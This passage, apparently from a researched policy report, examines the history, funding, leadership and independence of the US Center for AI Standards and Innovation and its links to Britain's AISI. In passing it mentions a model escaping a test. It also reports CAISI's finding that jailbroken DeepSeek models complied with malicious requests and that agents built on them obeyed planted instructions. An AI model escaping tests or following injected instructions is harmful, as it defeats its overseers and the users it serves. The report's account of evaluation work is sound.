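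Burnham has focused on persuading the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. An international agreement addresses the argument that one country cannot act alone, but it would take time and need the consent of the American government, which interrupted AISI's access in September.

The only bill in Burnham's announcement, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, will tighten rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, bring data centres and managed IT providers into scope, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If an AI agent attacked a hospital's systems, the hospital might therefore have to report the attack within a day. But the bill is not designed to make developers tell AISI when a model escapes a test.

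In his October speech, Narayan compared the present with 1833, when the government appointed its first four factory inspectors. He said Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. Britain has the reverse problem with frontier AI, since it has more than a hundred inspectors, by Narayan's count, but they have no legal power to examine a company's models without its permission.

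## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The United States has no law requiring developers to hand over their models either. Its testers work at US CAISI, which has about an eighth of AISI's budget and is part of NIST, the standards agency that Allen Astin ran when it was still the National Bureau of Standards. Since the start of 2025, the center has lost three directors and changed its name twice. It still tests models, but in June 2026 President Trump gave the most sensitive part of that work to the security agencies.

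### Why the Biden administration chose NIST

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order directing NIST to write guidelines for testing AI models. Two days later Vice-President Kamala Harris, in London for the Bletchley Park summit, announced the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST would house. Because NIST already existed, the institute could start at once, without the act of Congress that a new agency would have needed.

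AI developers also had reason to trust NIST. It has no power to fine them or ban their products, and in January 2023 it had published a voluntary guide to managing AI risks that many companies helped draft. Its scientists are also used to describing methods precisely enough for other laboratories to repeat them.

NIST had little money for the institute. Its first budget was $10 million, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference page. Britain had given its taskforce far more. Many of NIST's buildings were also in poor condition, and in 2023 the National Academies reported that leaks and power failures were delaying its research.

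The institute had no basis in statute, so the next administration could close it without Congress's approval. Biden's order also required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, which ended the reporting requirement, but the institute, which had no compulsory powers, stayed open.

### New names and a wider remit

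Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025 and soon joined Anthropic, one of the first two companies to sign a testing agreement with the institute. Nothing suggests that she favoured Anthropic while in office, but moves like this give outsiders a reason to wonder whether officials favour future employers.

The new administration was then dismissing recent hires across the federal government, because they had less job protection than their colleagues. NIST lost dozens of people. The institute was barely a year old, so many of its staff were at risk, but NIST does not seem to have published how many of them left. NIST's management was also unsettled. A June presentation by NIST (2025) lists an acting chief financial officer, an acting chief counsel and an acting head of the office that coordinates its standards work.

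In the same month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become US CAISI. It stayed in NIST and became industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI. AISI had also dropped "safety" from its name four months earlier, but it narrowed its work, whereas US CAISI took on more. According to NIST, US CAISI now also compares American systems with those of adversaries, tracks the adoption of foreign AI, and looks for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in foreign models. The White House's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, gave NIST still more work, naming it in more than 25 actions (NIST, 2026).

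The latest name, CAISSI, came from the president's choice of words. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The federal government now prefers "Super Intelligence" in official documents, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

The change also affected the agency's technical documents. A draft guide to uplift studies is now titled *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than any human, so the title could confuse foreign laboratories that want to use the guide. The problem is minor, but a standards agency that cannot choose its own technical terms is not very independent.

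### What it published about Chinese models

In September 2025 US CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. The testers used a common jailbreaking technique, wording requests to get past the models' safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey harmful instructions an attacker had planted in their material. Lutnick said the report showed that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

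Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so other laboratories could repeat these tests, and inventing a result would have been risky. But repeating a test does not show whether its questions were fair. The AI Action Plan had told US CAISI to examine whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and US CAISI did so in its 2025 report. That is a reasonable question about a model that Americans may use. It would be equally reasonable to ask what political positions American models repeat, but the plan gave no similar instruction about the American government's positions.

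US CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST, and later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. AISI also compared the cyber abilities of both models with those of closed models. This overlap is useful because a large, unexplained difference between the British and American results would have attracted attention.

A bigger problem is that since its change of name in 2025, US CAISI's full public reports on individual models seem to have been mostly or entirely about Chinese ones. American readers have therefore learned much more from it about the weaknesses of DeepSeek than about those of the models most of them use. There is an innocent explanation, since US CAISI needs no permission to test a model that anyone can download, while its agreements with American developers protect their trade secrets. But a developer can agree to publication,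 as Anthropic did in 2024 when the American body and AISI jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published their findings.

### Agreements with developers and other agencies

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements on access to their models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), US CAISI uses this access to test models before release for national security risks, mainly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The agreements are voluntary, so developers can release a model regardless of the findings.

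US CAISI may have more influence over developers because of its memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. Under the memorandum, US CAISI supports the evaluation of AI for USAi, a government platform where agencies can use AI tools. This gives companies that want federal customers a commercial reason to cooperate with testers, even without a law requiring it. The weakness is that a purchasing test normally takes place after a model is on sale.

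US CAISI has also signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops ways to study sensitive data without copying or exposing it. If these methods worked well on AI models, a second laboratory might check a test without seeing the developer's secrets. Nobody can easily do that today for AISI's or US CAISI's confidential tests.

### What the consortium's members decide

NIST launched a consortium alongside the institute in February 2024. It grew to more than 280 members, including the leading developers, universities, nonprofit organisations and some state and local governments. Members join by signing a cooperative research agreement with NIST. Under American law, NIST can contribute staff time, equipment and facilities to such an agreement, but it cannot fund its partners. Universities therefore join to take part in the work or to influence it.

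This avoids the circular flow of money at the Turing. Unlike the Turing's founders, consortium members have no seats on a governing board and no veto. They share methods and comment on drafts, but NIST decides what to publish. They do not choose which models US CAISI tests, appoint its head or approve its findings.

They can still have considerable influence over what counts as a proper test. The consortium now concentrates on AI innovation and adoption, with six task groups on different aspects of measuring and evaluating AI. A large developer can send an engineer to each group, while a small university department may struggle to staff one. If developers' engineers did most of the drafting, a guideline might leave out the tests their products tend to fail, even if no one asked for that. Publishing the comments on each draft would help outsiders notice such omissions.

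Outside experts can also work at US CAISI itself. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists federal jobs, collaborations with nonprofit organisations and places for guest researchers, who normally remain employed elsewhere. Guest researchers give a small body specialist help at low cost, but like secondees they may have divided loyalties, especially if their employer sells AI or receives money from a company that does.

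### Its leadership, budget and place in law

US CAISI has had no permanent head since July 2026. Collin Burns, an AI researcher, became director in April and left less than a week later, according to *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (24matins, 2026). ABC News reports that the administration fired him. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months and gave no public reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Raman also runs the rest of NIST. An acting head can keep tests going but is in a weak position to negotiate with other agencies over who should do them.

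Congress gave US CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Trump signed the Commerce Department's spending bill on 23 January, as the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026) records. Paying forty people at the top of the federal pay scale would use up the whole $10 million, leaving nothing for computing power. NIST does not seem to publish how many people work at US CAISI, though ABC News calls it "tiny".

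In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to give US CAISI a basis in law, with $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill would rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called that figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, which would have given the center slightly more funding than AISI. He withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the work would cost. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's limit on the number of technical experts the center could hire.

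The bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate, and there is no sign that it has. The 2027 budget was also late. On 12 November, six weeks into the financial year, senators were still working from a draft, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026). This uncertainty makes it hard to recruit researchers who have firm offers from companies.

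### The voluntary review window of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on testing the most capable AI models. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he had nearly signed a very similar order in late May and had invited leading AI executives to the ceremony, but the White House abruptly postponed it. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, some people in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30.

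The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and to set a threshold. A developer can then ask the government whether a model it is building is above the threshold, which would make it a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can lend the model to the government for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

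The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could lend a model for two days and still comply. The order also rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence for new models. The threshold is based only on cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. Testing for biological and chemical dangers therefore remains with US CAISI under its existing remit and agreements.

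The order divides the cyber work among several parts of government:

| Body | Its part in testing |
|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic spying agency | Its director decides which models are covered; it also helps to lead the classified tests and the voluntary framework |
| Treasury | Helps to lead the tests and framework; forms a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws |
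| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks | Helps to lead the tests and framework; its director advises on which models are covered |
| National Cyber Director, a White House official | Advises on the framework and on which models are covered |
| NIST, for the Commerce Department | Advises on the framework |
| US CAISI | Does not appear in the order; leads unclassified evaluations under NIST's remit |

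The agencies met their 1 August deadline for the framework. The White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still secret in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

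There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, but it is harder to justify hiding the rules of the review, such as how long agencies normally keep a model and what they do after a bad result. Congress and foreign governments cannot tell whether the system is working without that information. The same information mattered to AISI during the access dispute in September.

### Whether US CAISI lost influence

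The lawyers Austin and Barsky (2026) read the order as moving the NSA and the Treasury into central oversight roles. US CAISI had been testing models for cyber risks since 2024, yet its parent agency, NIST, only advises on the new framework. NIST's director is not among the officials whom the order says the NSA director should consult before deciding that a model is covered. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order the administration's "first direct engagement" with pre-deployment evaluation, although US CAISI was already doing such evaluations. The firm may have meant only that the White House itself had not been involved before, but the remark suggests that US CAISI carried little weight.

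Some evidence points the other way. The May draft left the commerce secretary out of the consultations, but the signed order included him, acting through NIST. Davis Wright Tremaine thought the new reviews might build on US CAISI's existing evaluations. It would be odd for the NSA to ignore the one civilian team that already had agreements with five developers and two years of experience. US CAISI also gained work on federal purchasing and on guidance for other evaluators.

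Overall, the center lost influence over the most important pre-release decisions, at least for cyber risks. This was partly a sensible division of labour, since the NSA has far more money and classified knowledge of real attacks that a standards agency lacks. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it may see a model's hacking ability as something to use as well as something to warn people about. It also seldom publishes what it learns.

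### The case that NIST helped it survive

The best evidence for this view is that in the first half of 2025 the new administration kept the institute in NIST and still wanted it to test models. The administration could easily have closed it. It disliked its predecessor's AI policy, had revoked the executive order behind much of that policy, and was cutting NIST itself. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, attributes the institute's survival to support from both parties, industry and the public.

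The group wanted the institute to survive, so it had reason to present the renaming as good news. But later events, including the unanimous committee vote of 2026, support the group's claim of bipartisan backing. A body that writes voluntary guidelines gives its opponents little to attack. If the institute had been able to delay a product or fine a company in 2024, some developers would probably have asked the new administration to abolish it. By August 2026, OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

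The institute's technical home only partly explains its survival. It also survived at least partly because it could be made useful to people who did not share its original purpose. The administration had a use for a body that could measure American models against Chinese ones, and developers preferred one federal contact to several. OpenAI's support may also have been self-interested, because a company facing calls for a regulator might well prefer a friendly tester with no powers.

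### The case that its findings are easy to steer

US CAISI answers to people whom the president can replace, as the Bureau did in 1953. In 2026 the administration removed one director within days. In the autumn it asked staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to Garance Burke for an article carried by ABC News. Critics told Burke that the administration might alter or soften findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought working closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money, as AISI's experience in Britain suggests.

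An informal arrangement is worse than a formal one in this respect because a private request to soften a sentence might leave no record. If the law made US CAISI report to the White House, Congress could ask for the reports and question whoever received them. The president also has political interests in the subject. In September he asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and the administration has not explained how it will check whether they comply. A critical report on one of those companies would embarrass him too.

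The halt in publishing reports on named models, which Congress has questioned, is harder to interpret. US CAISI has still issued guidance since then under its newest name, including the draft on uplift studies, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027, and a document on preparing for incidents during model training and testing. No developer loses sales because of this guidance, whereas a report on a named model could reduce its developer's sales.

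None of this proves that anyone has changed a result. Staff shortages, the lack of a permanent director or the new secrecy around cyber testing could also explain the missing reports. There is strong evidence that officials could steer US CAISI's findings but little evidence that they have, and there would probably be little even if they had. The 2025 report on DeepSeek may be the best example of how steering would work. Even if its figures were entirely accurate, the administration would still have shaped what the public learned by choosing whose models to examine and announcing what the results meant.

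The two accounts describe different things. NIST's technical reputation and lack of power helped keep the organisation alive, but did little to protect its director or its freedom to publish. Obernolte's bill would make US CAISI harder to abolish and easier to fund. It would not necessarily protect the center's findings, because the Bureau had already been established by Congress for half a century when Sinclair Weeks forced out its director.
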